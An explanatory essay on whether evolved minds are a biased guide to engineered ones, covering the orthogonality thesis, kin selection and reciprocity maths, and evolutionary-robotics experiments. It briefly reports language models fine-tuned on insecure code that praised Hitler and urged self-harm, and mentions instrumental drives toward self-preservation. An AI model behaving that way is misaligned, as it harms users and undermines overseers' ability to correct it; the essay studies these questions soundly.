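# Are evolved minds a representative sample of possible minds?

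## What is the argument that evolved minds are a biased sample?

Proponents of the argument that evolved minds are a biased sample hold that animals combine intelligence with social motives because of the way natural selection made them, so the combination is a poor guide to minds that engineers make by other means. Every intelligent animal that anyone has studied is a product of natural selection, which over many generations makes inherited traits more common if they help organisms survive and reproduce. In the human lineage, and in several others, those traits include social motives such as sympathy, loyalty and concern for reputation. The argument is an objection to the inference, made by some writers, that intelligence tends to bring kindness with it and that a very intelligent machine would therefore probably be kind.

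The argument concerns final goals, which are things an agent wants for their own sake. A prosocial drive is a motive to help others, cooperate with them or keep their good opinion, held as a final goal. If a shopkeeper gives correct change only because cheats lose customers, honesty is not a final goal for the shopkeeper and does not count as a prosocial drive, however reliable it is. Coupling is the observed tendency of intelligence and certain drives to occur together. Few people doubt that it exists among humans and some other animals, but there is disagreement about its cause.

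### The space of possible minds

The discussion's central image, a space of possible minds, comes from the computer scientist Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper "The structure of the space of possible minds", which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman began by observing that adults' minds differ from infants', that minds differ between cultures, and that human minds differ from those of chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and all of these from machines. He denied both that a single boundary separates things with minds from things without them and that minds lie along a smooth scale. The space, he wrote, has "not two but many extremes". He wanted researchers to classify what different minds can do and then work out which mechanisms give them those abilities.

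The space of possible minds, a phrase from Sloman, is the set of all ways a mind could be built. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in it the biological minds of this planet, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of artificial mind that people might build. Known animal minds are therefore a small part even of the minds that evolution could produce. Ball reports that Sloman nonetheless urged AI researchers to pay more attention to squirrels, weaver birds and spiders, and less to how closely a machine resembles a person.

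The use of this image to warn against generalising from humans owes more to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, draws a map on which all humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much from one another. Wider regions of enhanced and successor minds surround the dot, and all other possible minds lie beyond them. He then argues that about two to the trillionth power minds have designs that fit into a trillion bits, so the claim that all minds do X has that many chances to be false, and the claim that some mind does X has that many chances to be true. He thinks people who feel sure what a generic mind would do have usually imagined themselves in its place.

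The counting argument works well against claims that all possible minds, or none of them, have some trait. It is much weaker against claims about what most minds are like or what a mind will probably be like, which are the claims that people who expect kind machines generally make. A large number of possible minds also doesn't show that their motives vary. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking one with a favourite number and repeatedly copying it with the next number up. The proof works, but every mind in the series could have the same motives.

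Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, and pointed to ATP synthase, a molecular machine that animals, plants and bacteria share almost unchanged. A reader, Phil Goetz, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but objected that a common building block does not limit what can be built from it, just as English documents all contain the word "the" but can be as different as *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu.

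The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same point about scale in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by comparing the political theorist Hannah Arendt with the television comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different, but Bostrom argues that this is only because people calibrate their judgement on other humans. The two brains would look nearly identical side by side, and even more alike under a microscope, which would show the same layers of cortex, types of neuron and neurotransmitters. He therefore places Arendt and Hill close together in the wider space of possible minds. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that differences which look small can matter a great deal to how a brain functions, so the comparison is better evidence that humans share a design than of how far apart their minds are.

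### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's picture leads to what he named the orthogonality thesis. He treats intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Even if objective moral facts exist and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, he argues, an agent could be highly intelligent in this sense while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. He also doesn't need David Hume's doctrine that beliefs alone never motivate action. It is enough that an agent could have some standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs recommend.

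The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have room for very complicated goals. An intelligent mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom says in another footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. It also doesn't specify how likely different goals are, so someone could accept it and still expect nearly all the intelligent machines people build to be friendly, or nearly all of them to be hostile.

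Bostrom supports the biased-sample argument by comparing a space alien, which he assumes evolved, with an artificial mind. It would not be very surprising if the alien cared about food, temperature, injury, disease, predators, reproduction or protecting its young. If its species were social, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care at all about any of these things for their own sake. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. Humans can guess more about the alien's motives because they know something about the evolutionary process that produced it.

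Bostrom adds that an AI with a simple goal of this sort would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That is a prediction about engineering and does not follow from the orthogonality thesis. He made it in 2012, when it was natural to imagine a programmer writing the goal down, which is not how developers build today's leading systems.

### How developers make a mind without natural selection

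A modern language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights, or parameters. Developers choose the network's general layout, but a method called gradient descent sets the weights. It works out how the network's error would change if each weight were slightly different, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error, and repeats. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this calculation covers billions or trillions of weights for every new batch of text.

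Training has two main phases, which *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes as having almost nothing in common except the weights. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text from books, web pages, archives and code repositories, most of it written by people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result a base model. It can continue a text in almost any style, but it is not yet an assistant.

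Post-training does that. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In one common version, people choose between the model's answers, and developers train a second network to predict those choices and do the scoring in their place. In another, the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly or a sum is right. *Who Put the I in AI?* points out that nobody inspects the model's internal states at this stage. The scores depend on what the model does, so good scores do not by themselves show what final goals it has, or whether it has any.

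Training a language model involves no parents, offspring or body that can starve. In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares the pressures that shaped animals and language models. Animals had to survive in a dangerous world, reproduce, and manage bonds, coalitions and enemies. Language models had to imitate human text, then earn rewards on set tasks, and then please enough users to do well in commercial tests. Karpathy calls animal intelligence a single point, or "a little cloud", in a large space of possible minds. He also says the contrast is muddled because language models absorb so much that humans have made.

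### The argument step by step

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. All the intelligent minds that people had observed before the arrival of capable AI systems passed through natural selection.
2. Natural selection favours goals that serve survival and reproduction, and many animals survive and reproduce in groups, where prosocial drives can pay.
3. The observed coupling of intelligence and prosocial drives may therefore come from natural selection and owe little to intelligence as such.
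4. The coupling is therefore weak evidence about minds that did not pass through natural selection.

The argument treats natural selection as a selection filter, which is any process that lets some minds come into being or persist and excludes others according to how they behave. Professional orchestras filter musicians in a similar way. Someone who had met musicians only in these orchestras might notice that people who read music fluently almost always own formal black clothes. Orchestras require both, so the pattern would appear even if reading music did not lead people to buy black clothes. It would therefore be a poor guide to whether a pianist who records at home owns such clothes.

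The opening premise now needs a qualification. Karpathy describes language models as humanity's first contact with non-animal intelligence. The argument is meant to be about such minds, and they are now also possible evidence on whether it is right. That evidence is hard to interpret because the models were trained on text from people, who were shaped by natural selection.

The premise about what selection favours is uncontroversial for goals such as finding food and avoiding injury, but for prosocial drives it holds only in certain conditions. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* notes that lions routinely kill cubs that are not their own, and that some primates do the same. Anyone who explains human kindness by natural selection therefore has to say which features of human ancestry led selection to favour it. Biologists have several candidate accounts but no complete theory.

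For the argument to work, it is enough that natural selection may be the source of the link between intelligence and kindness. Its proponents do not have to prove that intelligence contributes nothing to kindness. If natural selection would have produced sociable, intelligent apes anyway, their existence does little to show whether intelligence contributed to their sociability. Both causes could be at work, and observing the apes alone would not distinguish their effects.

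*Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, supports the conclusion with an analogy to robot arms. A person who knew only biological arms might expect any working arm to have soft skin and a supply of blood. Animal arms have both mostly because of what evolution could easily build. Robot arms are made of metal, run on electricity and work well. The analogy makes the form of the argument clear, but engineers know what blood does for an arm and have another way to do it, while nobody has comparable knowledge of everything that sympathy or loyalty does for an intelligent mind.

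### What does not follow

The argument doesn't show that engineered minds will lack prosocial drives. Because the coupling is weak evidence, it should only slightly change expectations based on other considerations. Developers might train such drives in deliberately, models might pick them up from human writing, or the drives might prove useful for reasons unrelated to ancestry.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further. They would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only one alien species in a hundred cared about outsiders, and they think such care is much less likely still to appear spontaneously in an AI trained on text prediction and artificial tasks. Their view also requires that human kindness depended on particular accidents of primate history and that gradient descent has many other solutions available. Someone could accept all four steps above and reject both of these claims.

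The argument also applies to unattractive motives. Bostrom's evolved alien might resent free-riders as well as love its offspring, and Karpathy's list of drives that natural selection instilled in animals includes dominance, status and the pursuit of power. If animal kindness is weak evidence that machines will be kind, animal aggression is weak evidence that they will be aggressive. (Bostrom has a separate reason to expect some self-protective behaviour, instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence.)

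### The case that intelligence tends to bring kindness

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defends a version of the opposing inference. He accepts that a superintelligence could in principle care only about paperclips, but rejects what he calls the practically relevant version of the orthogonality thesis. He proposes instead a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", which holds that intelligence and good goals are distinct but do not vary independently. He suggests that when they diverge widely, something has usually acted to separate them.

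His main evidence is the history of education. Learning has helped people achieve their goals, including terrible ones, and he grants that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan had never learned to build nuclear weapons. But he argues that learning has, on the whole, also improved people's goals by extending their sympathy to more people and helping to end slavery. He treats the Second World War as a civilisation-scale test, which the more moral side won partly because it attracted the more thoughtful scientists. He finds it odd to suppose that a machine could master moral philosophy well enough to deceive everyone and never use it to question its own directive to make paperclips, though he considers this possible, if not trivial.

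The biased-sample argument applies here because all the historical evidence comes from humans. The people whose sympathies education widened had sympathies to begin with, so the abolition of slavery doesn't show whether the same lessons would improve the goals of a mind that started with none. JimV, a commenter on Aaronson's post, made a similar point, observing that evolution gave humans their drives, "both empathic and competitive", whereas engineers will supply an AI's. Aaronson replied that this was very well said.

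His point about moral philosophy does not depend on history in the same way. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung replies to it by predicting that a superintelligent system with final goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, whatever its capacity for moral judgement. He offers tentative reasons to expect the orthogonality thesis to hold for systems that developers build with something like present methods, especially reinforcement learning.

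Another argument for the optimistic conclusion is that good conduct is useful. Yampolskiy reports Mark Waser's proposal that cooperation and sociability are so effective for accomplishing goals that intelligent machines would have a drive towards them. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which greater intelligence might lead to better behaviour: the agent might find good conduct useful, might acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each is either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers aim for it. Even if the first occurred, the machine would behave well only as long as doing so was useful to it.

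Aaronson has since changed his emphasis. His *The Evil Vector* (2025) discusses an experiment in which language models trained to write insecure code also praised Hitler and urged users to kill themselves. Very different kinds of good and bad behaviour seemed to be linked, even in something that natural selection did not make. Aaronson found this reassuring, but he attributed the link to what counts as good and evil in the training text and declined to read it as support for moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Later that year, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he wrote that he did not know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities in the sense that will matter in practice, and that governments should take a more cautious approach to AI.

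## How does natural selection limit the goals that evolved minds have?

Natural selection happens whenever members of a population differ, offspring resemble their parents in the traits that vary, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out these three conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970). He called them necessary and sufficient in a later version, which the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes.

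Natural selection does not require a shortage of resources. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population grows, although neither takes anything from the other. He also describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues copied RNA molecules in a test tube. When they added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the mutant becomes about 1,400 times more common relative to the original in 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutation brought no advantage. Which variants selection favors therefore depends on their surroundings.

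Natural selection acts on goals because they affect behaviour. If some animals inherit an indifference to food or mating, they leave fewer offspring than the others. Their offspring inherit the indifference and also leave fewer, and after enough generations the indifferent lineage is gone. Lewontin gives a formula for a simple case, competition between two kinds of pollen. If one kind does m times as well as the other, the frequency of the inferior gene falls to roughly 1/m of its previous value each generation. For one pair of genes in evening primroses, m was 2.7, enough to make the inferior gene ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. By the same formula, a 1% advantage would take about 231 generations to do the same, which is still a short time in the history of most species.

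However, a goal can survive natural selection if it makes no difference to how many descendants an animal leaves. A strange goal can also survive if it happens to produce behaviour that helps the animal leave descendants. Bostrom's imaginary agent that wants only to count grains of sand might feed itself and avoid predators, because it must stay alive to keep counting. But it would have much less reason to raise young, so a lineage of such agents would probably end.

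### Minds that died out and minds that never arose

A kind of mind may be missing from nature because it arose and died out, or because the mutations needed to produce it never occurred. The same is true of bodies. No animal has steel skin, and Yudkowsky writes in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter* that steel skin would be no use to an organism, in evolutionary terms, if it reduced reproductive capacity by 1%. But it is at least as likely that no series of mutations ever led to steel skin as that selection removed it.

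Mutation can only alter what is already there, and each intermediate form has to survive and reproduce. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a related point in the journal Evolution and Cognition (1997). Sharks and killer whales have similar shapes, partly because the same hydrodynamics apply to both. But each also keeps features of its own ancestors, and the killer whale is more closely related to bears than to sharks. An engineer designing a fast swimmer would not have to start from either ancestor.

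Yudkowsky discusses at length a mind that evolution has not produced, one whose only final goal is to spread its genes. It would eat because it knew that food helps it reproduce, and would stop eating sweets if they became harmful. It would have no interest in sex with contraception. Some people object that an animal without a separate drive to eat would starve. Yudkowsky replies that it would eat if it wanted to reproduce and knew that starving would prevent that. He concludes that such a mind is possible in principle and would be an improvement on the human one by evolution's standard.

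Yudkowsky explains the absence of a mind devoted to spreading its genes by the limits on what evolution can build. Evolution cannot reorganise a working brain in one step, the way a programmer can reorganise a program's code without changing what it does. Brains also evolved for many millions of years before any could grasp an idea as abstract as reproductive success, and humans have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries. Yudkowsky allows that another billion years of selection might produce such a mind.

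A goal may be missing from evolved minds because the lineages that had it died out, or because no mind with that goal ever arose. Extinction is some evidence that a lineage's goals served it badly where it lived, although the lineage may also have been unlucky. If a mind never arose, its absence is no evidence about how well it would have worked. Researchers can seldom tell which happened, because fossils preserve little evidence of motives.

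### Why selection produces proxies for reproduction

Evolution built brains that find certain things rewarding. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn may store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer, but it doesn't need to work any of this out. In Yudkowsky's account, an apple tastes good to the animal, which only has to learn how to get more apples. The taste is a proxy, something an animal pursues for its own sake. Selection favoured pursuing it because it coincided with reproduction often enough in the past. Hunger and affection for one's young are also proxies.

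Campbell called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they select on behalf of natural selection. In his words, vicarious processes "short-cut selection by the life and death of genetic variants". Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, illustrates the idea with a bitter berry. Natural selection could remove animals that eat poisonous fruit by letting them die, but a dislike of bitter tastes makes an animal spit the berry out before the poison can kill it. The dislike evolved because animals without it died more often.

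One vicarious selector can also build on another. Pain makes an animal pull away from a thorn, and an animal that can recognise a thorn bush and imagine the pain can avoid the bush altogether. Campbell was mainly interested in perception and knowledge, and Heylighen extends his scheme to values in general. The extension seems reasonable for taste and pain, but it is more speculative for fairness or beauty, where nobody has traced the steps in comparable detail.

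Proxies for fitness are sometimes wrong. Heylighen notes, for example, that some sweet fruit is poisonous. Selection removes animals that systematically make such mistakes, but slowly, and their surroundings can change faster. Yudkowsky argues that when human ancestors became able to plan, they used this ability to pursue what they already found rewarding, because attaching a planner to the old rewards was a much smaller change than rebuilding the whole system around reproduction. Their descendants, who invented contraception, have "a thousand shards of desire" in place of evolution's single criterion, and they pursue these desires whether or not they have children as a result.

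Natural selection depends only on numbers of descendants, but it can produce a prosocial drive, which by definition is a final goal, if that drive acts as a proxy for reproduction. Parents who love their children do not usually love them as a means of spreading genes, even if the capacity for love spread because it had that effect. Many different proxies could have had the same effect. For example, pleasure in eating and fear of starving both lead an animal to eat, so the need for food does not determine which of them it will have.

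### When helping relatives pays

Helping others looks like a poor proxy. Suppose that an act of help reduces the helper's number of offspring by c and increases the recipient's by b, where b is larger than c. If helpers and non-helpers meet at random, both kinds receive the same amount of help on average, but only helpers incur the loss of c. Non-helpers therefore leave more offspring, and helpers disappear.

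Relatives are an exception because they are likely to carry the same genes. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, measured this likelihood by relatedness, written r, the expected fraction of one individual's genes that have copies in the other through a common ancestor. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings, 1/8 for cousins and close to 0 for strangers. (Yudkowsky points out that people share about 95% of their genes with chimpanzees, but this is irrelevant here. A gene that everybody has cannot become more common, so only genes that vary within the population count.)

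Under Hamilton's rule, altruism towards relatives can evolve when rb > c (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Sociobiology*). *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak 2006) includes a short derivation based on work by Alan Grafen. The derivation assumes that a fraction r of each individual's interactions are with relatives who behave as it does, and the rest are with random members of the population, a fraction x of whom are helpers.

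- A helper always receives b from its relatives and receives it from a fraction x of the others, and it pays c every time. Its average payoff is rb + (1 − r)xb − c.
- A non-helper pays nothing and gets nothing from its relatives, who don't help either. Its average payoff is (1 − r)xb.

Subtracting one from the other leaves rb − c. Helpers do better whenever this is positive, however common or rare they are.

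With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favors helping a full sibling, because half of 3 is 1.5, which is more than 1. It does not favor helping a half-sibling, because a quarter of 3 is only 0.75. If r is zero, no benefit to the recipient, however large, can outweigh the loss to the helper. On this account parental care is a special case of helping kin. Hamilton thought the relation between parent and offspring was special only because it is close and one party is better placed to help the other. He also showed that a gene that gives an advantage to its carriers' siblings spreads half as fast as one that gives the same advantage to the carriers themselves.

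Experimenters have since tested the rule on evolving robots, but biologists disagree about how much it explains. The course notes *Cultural Evolution* describe a 2010 challenge by Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson, who argued that Hamilton's method of accounting is equivalent to standard population genetics and sometimes gives less insight. That dispute is mostly about how best to describe evolution in real populations. The derivation above shows that selection can favour help that reduces the helper's own reproduction, and that in this model it does so because of relatedness.

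### When helping pays in repeated dealings

Unrelated individuals can also gain by helping each other if they are likely to meet again. Nowak compares constant defectors, who never help, with conditional cooperators, who play tit-for-tat by helping in the first round and then copying the other's previous move. After each round, the same two individuals play another with probability w, so the average number of rounds is 1/(1 − w).

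Two conditional cooperators help each other every time, and each gains b − c per round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator gains b in the first round and nothing afterwards. In a population of conditional cooperators, a rare defector therefore does worse than everyone else if

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − wb, which simplifies to w > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round has to be more than one in three.

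| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Total for each of two conditional cooperators | Total for a defector who meets one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 9/10 | 10 | 20 | 3 |

If there is no chance of another round, the defector wins 3 to 2. A conditional cooperator can't withhold help later, so it helps everyone once.

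The condition explains how cooperation persists better than how it starts. Nowak notes that constant defection is also stable, whatever the value of w. A lone conditional cooperator among defectors loses 1 to each new partner, while the defectors neither gain nor lose from one another. Cooperation might have started among relatives, since early cooperators who dealt mainly with relatives would often have met other cooperators. The calculation also assumes that nobody makes mistakes. When Nowak's models allow for errors and a wider range of strategies, populations often cycle between constant defection, tit-for-tat and unconditional help.

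Neither derivation involves motives. A very simple organism could follow tit-for-tat, and so could a far-sighted egoist, like a shopkeeper who is honest only to keep customers. These payoffs explain a prosocial drive only when combined with the account of proxies. Among animals that cannot calculate the value of future rounds, selection may favour those that enjoy the company of partners who have helped them and are angry with partners who have not. Yudkowsky's list of things that organisms evolved to find rewarding includes helping siblings and forming strong alliances. The proxy explanation is plausible, but the mathematics does not rule out minds that get the same benefits by calculation.

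### Why the same process also favours rivalry and deceit

Yudkowsky's list also includes scaring off competitors. Hamilton's calculation covers harm as well as help. He concluded that selection tends to favour genes that restrict giving to the nearest relatives and direct taking at the most distant ones.

Reversing the earlier numbers shows this. Suppose an animal can gain 1 by making another animal lose 3. If the victim is a full sibling, the loss counts for half of 3, or 1.5, so selection does not favour the act. If the victim is a half-sibling, the loss counts for only 0.75, so selection does favour it. If the victim is unrelated, selection favours the act however much damage it does, unless the victim or its allies can retaliate. Selection could therefore make an animal devoted to its full siblings and ruthless towards strangers.

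Heylighen goes further and argues that natural selection promotes selfishness. Organisms had to compete for resources, he says, so they evolved a drive to acquire as much as possible and to keep others from doing so. He attributes dominance hierarchies among animals and human struggles for wealth and power to this drive, which he argues AI systems lack. Lewontin's bacteria suggest a qualification, since selection also occurs when food is plentiful, and an animal then gains nothing by driving others away from it. Like cooperation, rivalry depends on particular conditions, though scarcity has been common in the history of life.

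Deceit can be advantageous wherever cooperation depends on reputation. In another of Nowak's models, individuals help anyone they do not know to be a defector. The recipient gains b, the helper loses c, and q is the chance that an individual knows another's reputation. Cooperators gain b − c from one another, while a defector among them gains b(1 − q). With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators gain 2. A defector they recognise 80% of the time gains only 0.6, but one that hides its record and is recognised only 20% of the time gains 2.4, more than the cooperators. A concern for reputation can therefore support real helpfulness, but it also gives an advantage to anyone who can look helpful without helping.

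Campbell made a similar contrast. One can argue that natural selection would not have given people eyes that regularly mislead them, but he thought nobody would find it plausible that natural selection had also given scientists trustworthy colleagues. Where scientists can trust one another, he credited fragile social systems that evolved culturally rather than innate honesty.

Loyalty to a group can arise in a similar way. Nowak describes a model in which individuals help only members of their own group. Defectors do better within each group, but groups with more cooperators grow faster and split more often. Whenever a group splits, another group, chosen at random, dies. If there are many groups and splits are rare, cooperation spreads when b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups. With b = 3, c = 1 and 100 groups, the maximum group size must be below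 200. The model does not include hostility to outsiders, but each group that splits still replaces another.

These conditions apply to average results in the places where ancestors lived, and proxies can lead animals to act well outside them. An animal that grows fond of whoever shares its nest will usually be fond of its siblings, but also of any unrelated infant that happens to be there. Hostile drives can spread in the same way. A driver may badly want to humiliate a stranger who has overtaken him, although they are not competing for anything and will never meet again.

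## What drives appear when experimenters choose what is selected?

Researchers can evolve robots, computer programs and farm animals under selection pressures they choose, though they cannot rerun the history of life this way. In artificial evolution, they start with a varied population, copy the members that do best on some measure, make random changes to the copies, and repeat. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith, who wanted such experiments because biologists had only one evolving system to study and could not wait for interstellar flight to bring them another.

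These experiments come closest to directly testing the biased-sample argument. If intelligence and prosocial drives occur together because of natural selection, a different selection criterion should produce different drives, even in agents with the same abilities.

### Robots that signal honestly and robots that mislead

The roboticist Dario Floreano and the biologist Laurent Keller ran several of the best-known experiments with colleagues. Each of their small wheeled robots is controlled by a small neural network that turns sensor readings into movements. The robot's genome is a list of numbers that sets the strengths of the network's connections. The genomes in the first generation are random, so those robots behave randomly.

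Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put ten robots at a time into an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. It gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Switching it on carried no penalty in itself, but a robot that drew others to the food had to compete with them, because only eight of the ten could feed at once.

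The researchers simulated 100 colonies of ten robots for 500 generations. Colony members were clones in some populations and unrelated in others. The researchers also varied selection, copying either the best 20% of individual robots or random robots from the best 20% of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times.

| Colony members | What the researchers selected | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
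| Clones | The best colonies | Useful signals. Robots that used light to mark poison did so 82.3% of the time when they detected it |
| Clones | The best individuals | Useful signals, but poison-markers signalled only 18.3% of the time |
| Unrelated | The best colonies | Useful signals, but poison-markers signalled only 24.0% of the time |
| Unrelated | The best individuals | Misleading signals. Colonies did worse than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled |

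When whole colonies of cloned robots were selected together, 12 of the 20 populations evolved to light up near food and approach blue light. The other eight lit up near poison, and in seven of those the robots avoided blue light. Marking food worked better, with an average score of 259.6 compared with 197.0 for marking poison, but no population switched systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would have disrupted communication. The same selection method therefore produced two conventions, depending on which arose first.

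Unrelated robots selected as individuals evolved to shine their lights when they were far from the food, but in 17 of the 20 populations robots were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots in early generations lit up at random and gathered at the food, so there was more blue light there and robots that approached it did better. Once most robots did this, a robot could reduce the competition for food by lighting up somewhere else.

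All four kinds of population became good at finding food, so foraging skill did not make a robot an honest signaller. The colonies of clones selected as whole colonies were the best foragers and also the most reliable signallers. Someone who had seen only those colonies might have concluded that foraging skill leads to honesty, which is the mistake that the biased-sample argument warns against. The robots had the same sensors and the same network of ten inputs and three outputs in every treatment. The treatments differed in which robots shared a colony and which ones the researchers copied.

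Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed the deceptive case more closely in a second experiment, reported in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They again simulated 100 groups of ten unrelated robots for 500 generations, selected the best individuals, and repeated the process in 20 separate lines. In generation 16, the light gave the most information about where the food was. Robots then began to light up less near food, and the information fell quickly until about generation 46, but it never reached zero.

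Mitri and colleagues explain that selection against revealing the food's location weakened as it succeeded. When blue light is a good guide to food, other robots tend to follow it, which harms a robot that lights up there. When the light is a poor guide, few robots follow it and lighting up does little harm. Large differences between individuals could therefore persist. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Most robots were attracted to blue light, but about a third avoided it. A population that has undergone strong selection can still contain a wide range of dispositions if the differences between them no longer affect reproduction much.

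### Robots that share with relatives

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the prediction that selection favours helping when relatedness exceeds the ratio of the helper's fitness loss to the recipient's fitness gain. Biologists can seldom measure those losses and gains in living organisms, even bacteria, but the researchers could set them in a simulation.

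The researchers simulated populations of 200 groups of eight robots, and each group had eight food items to push to a white wall. One output of a robot's network determined whether it kept the reward for an item or gave it up. A robot that gave up its reward received nothing, and the other seven shared a reward equally. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of the reward given up to the reward shared, and ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations.

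Sharing became common whenever relatedness was greater than the cost-benefit ratio, and rare whenever relatedness was smaller. At a ratio of only 0.01, robots with any relatives in their group shared nearly everything, while unrelated robots shared almost nothing. When relatedness equalled the ratio, selection favoured neither more nor less sharing, and the average level stayed close to its initial 50%. Individual populations drifted far apart in these cases, and sharing varied more than ten times as much between them as it did when selection favoured more or less sharing.

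The result was in one respect inevitable, since the researchers set the payoffs that Hamilton's rule describes. It was less clear whether the rule would hold under complicated genetics. Its usual derivations assume that mutations have small effects and that genes act independently. The rule held even though neither assumption was true of these robots. In one of the treatments that the researchers examined in detail, 40.4% of mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and the effect of a mutation depended on another gene in 59.3% of cases.

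However, the experiment left out much that matters to social animals. The robots could not recognise relatives or remember how others had treated them, and the benefit of sharing did not depend on how many others shared. The researchers created relatedness by cloning some members of each group, so each group contained clones and strangers but no siblings or cousins.

A related experiment separates cooperation that benefits the helper from altruism, which does not. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes 100 groups of ten robots that pushed tokens to a wall. Small tokens rewarded only the robot that pushed them, while large tokens needed at least two robots but rewarded the whole group. When there were only large tokens, robots evolved to push them together in all 20 populations. When there were both, unrelated robots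 always specialised in small ones, which brought them the same reward for less effort. According to Winfield, related robots went on pushing large tokens together, although this lowered their own scores. The unrelated robots kept the capacity to cooperate, but selection favoured those that pushed small tokens.

Reciprocity has proved harder to evolve in robots than kindness to kin. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes a population of 100 robots that evolved for 500 generations in ten separate simulations. Robots paired with clones of themselves evolved to help their partners. Robots paired at random evolved to forage efficiently and actively avoided helping, doing so less often than chance would produce. Giving robots a memory of their partners did not lead to reciprocity when reciprocity required many mutations to accumulate. Nowak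 calculated that conditional cooperation can be beneficial when partners are likely to meet again, but a beneficial strategy can still never arise because its partly built versions bring no advantage.

### Behaviour that nobody rewarded directly

The evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala objected to such work, saying "Computers can give you only what you put in" (O'Neill, 2003, *Digital Evolution*). Experimenters do write the rules, and errors in those rules sometimes affect the results. Christoph Adami, who developed the evolution program Avida, recalled leaving early versions to run overnight and finding that a bug had sent evolution in a strange direction.

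But experimenters often get traits they did not intend. Tierra, a system that the ecologist Thomas Ray built before Avida, contained computer programs that copied themselves. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) explain in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* that the only selection pressure in Tierra was for fast copying. This favoured short programs, which take less time to copy. Some programs became even shorter by losing their copying instructions and running their neighbours' instead. Tierra allowed programs to execute each other's code, so this cheating helped them reproduce faster even though Ray had written no rule to reward it.

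Floreano and Keller's robots showed something closer to a drive for self-preservation. The researchers placed robots in a dark arena with a charging area in one corner. A full battery lasted 50 steps and a trial lasted 150, so a robot had to recharge at least twice to keep moving throughout. The researchers scored robots for moving fast and keeping away from the walls. Recharging earned nothing, and time in the corner earned very little. After 200 generations in a population of 100, the best robots explored widely, returned to the charging area when about 10% of their charge remained, and left as soon as they had turned round.

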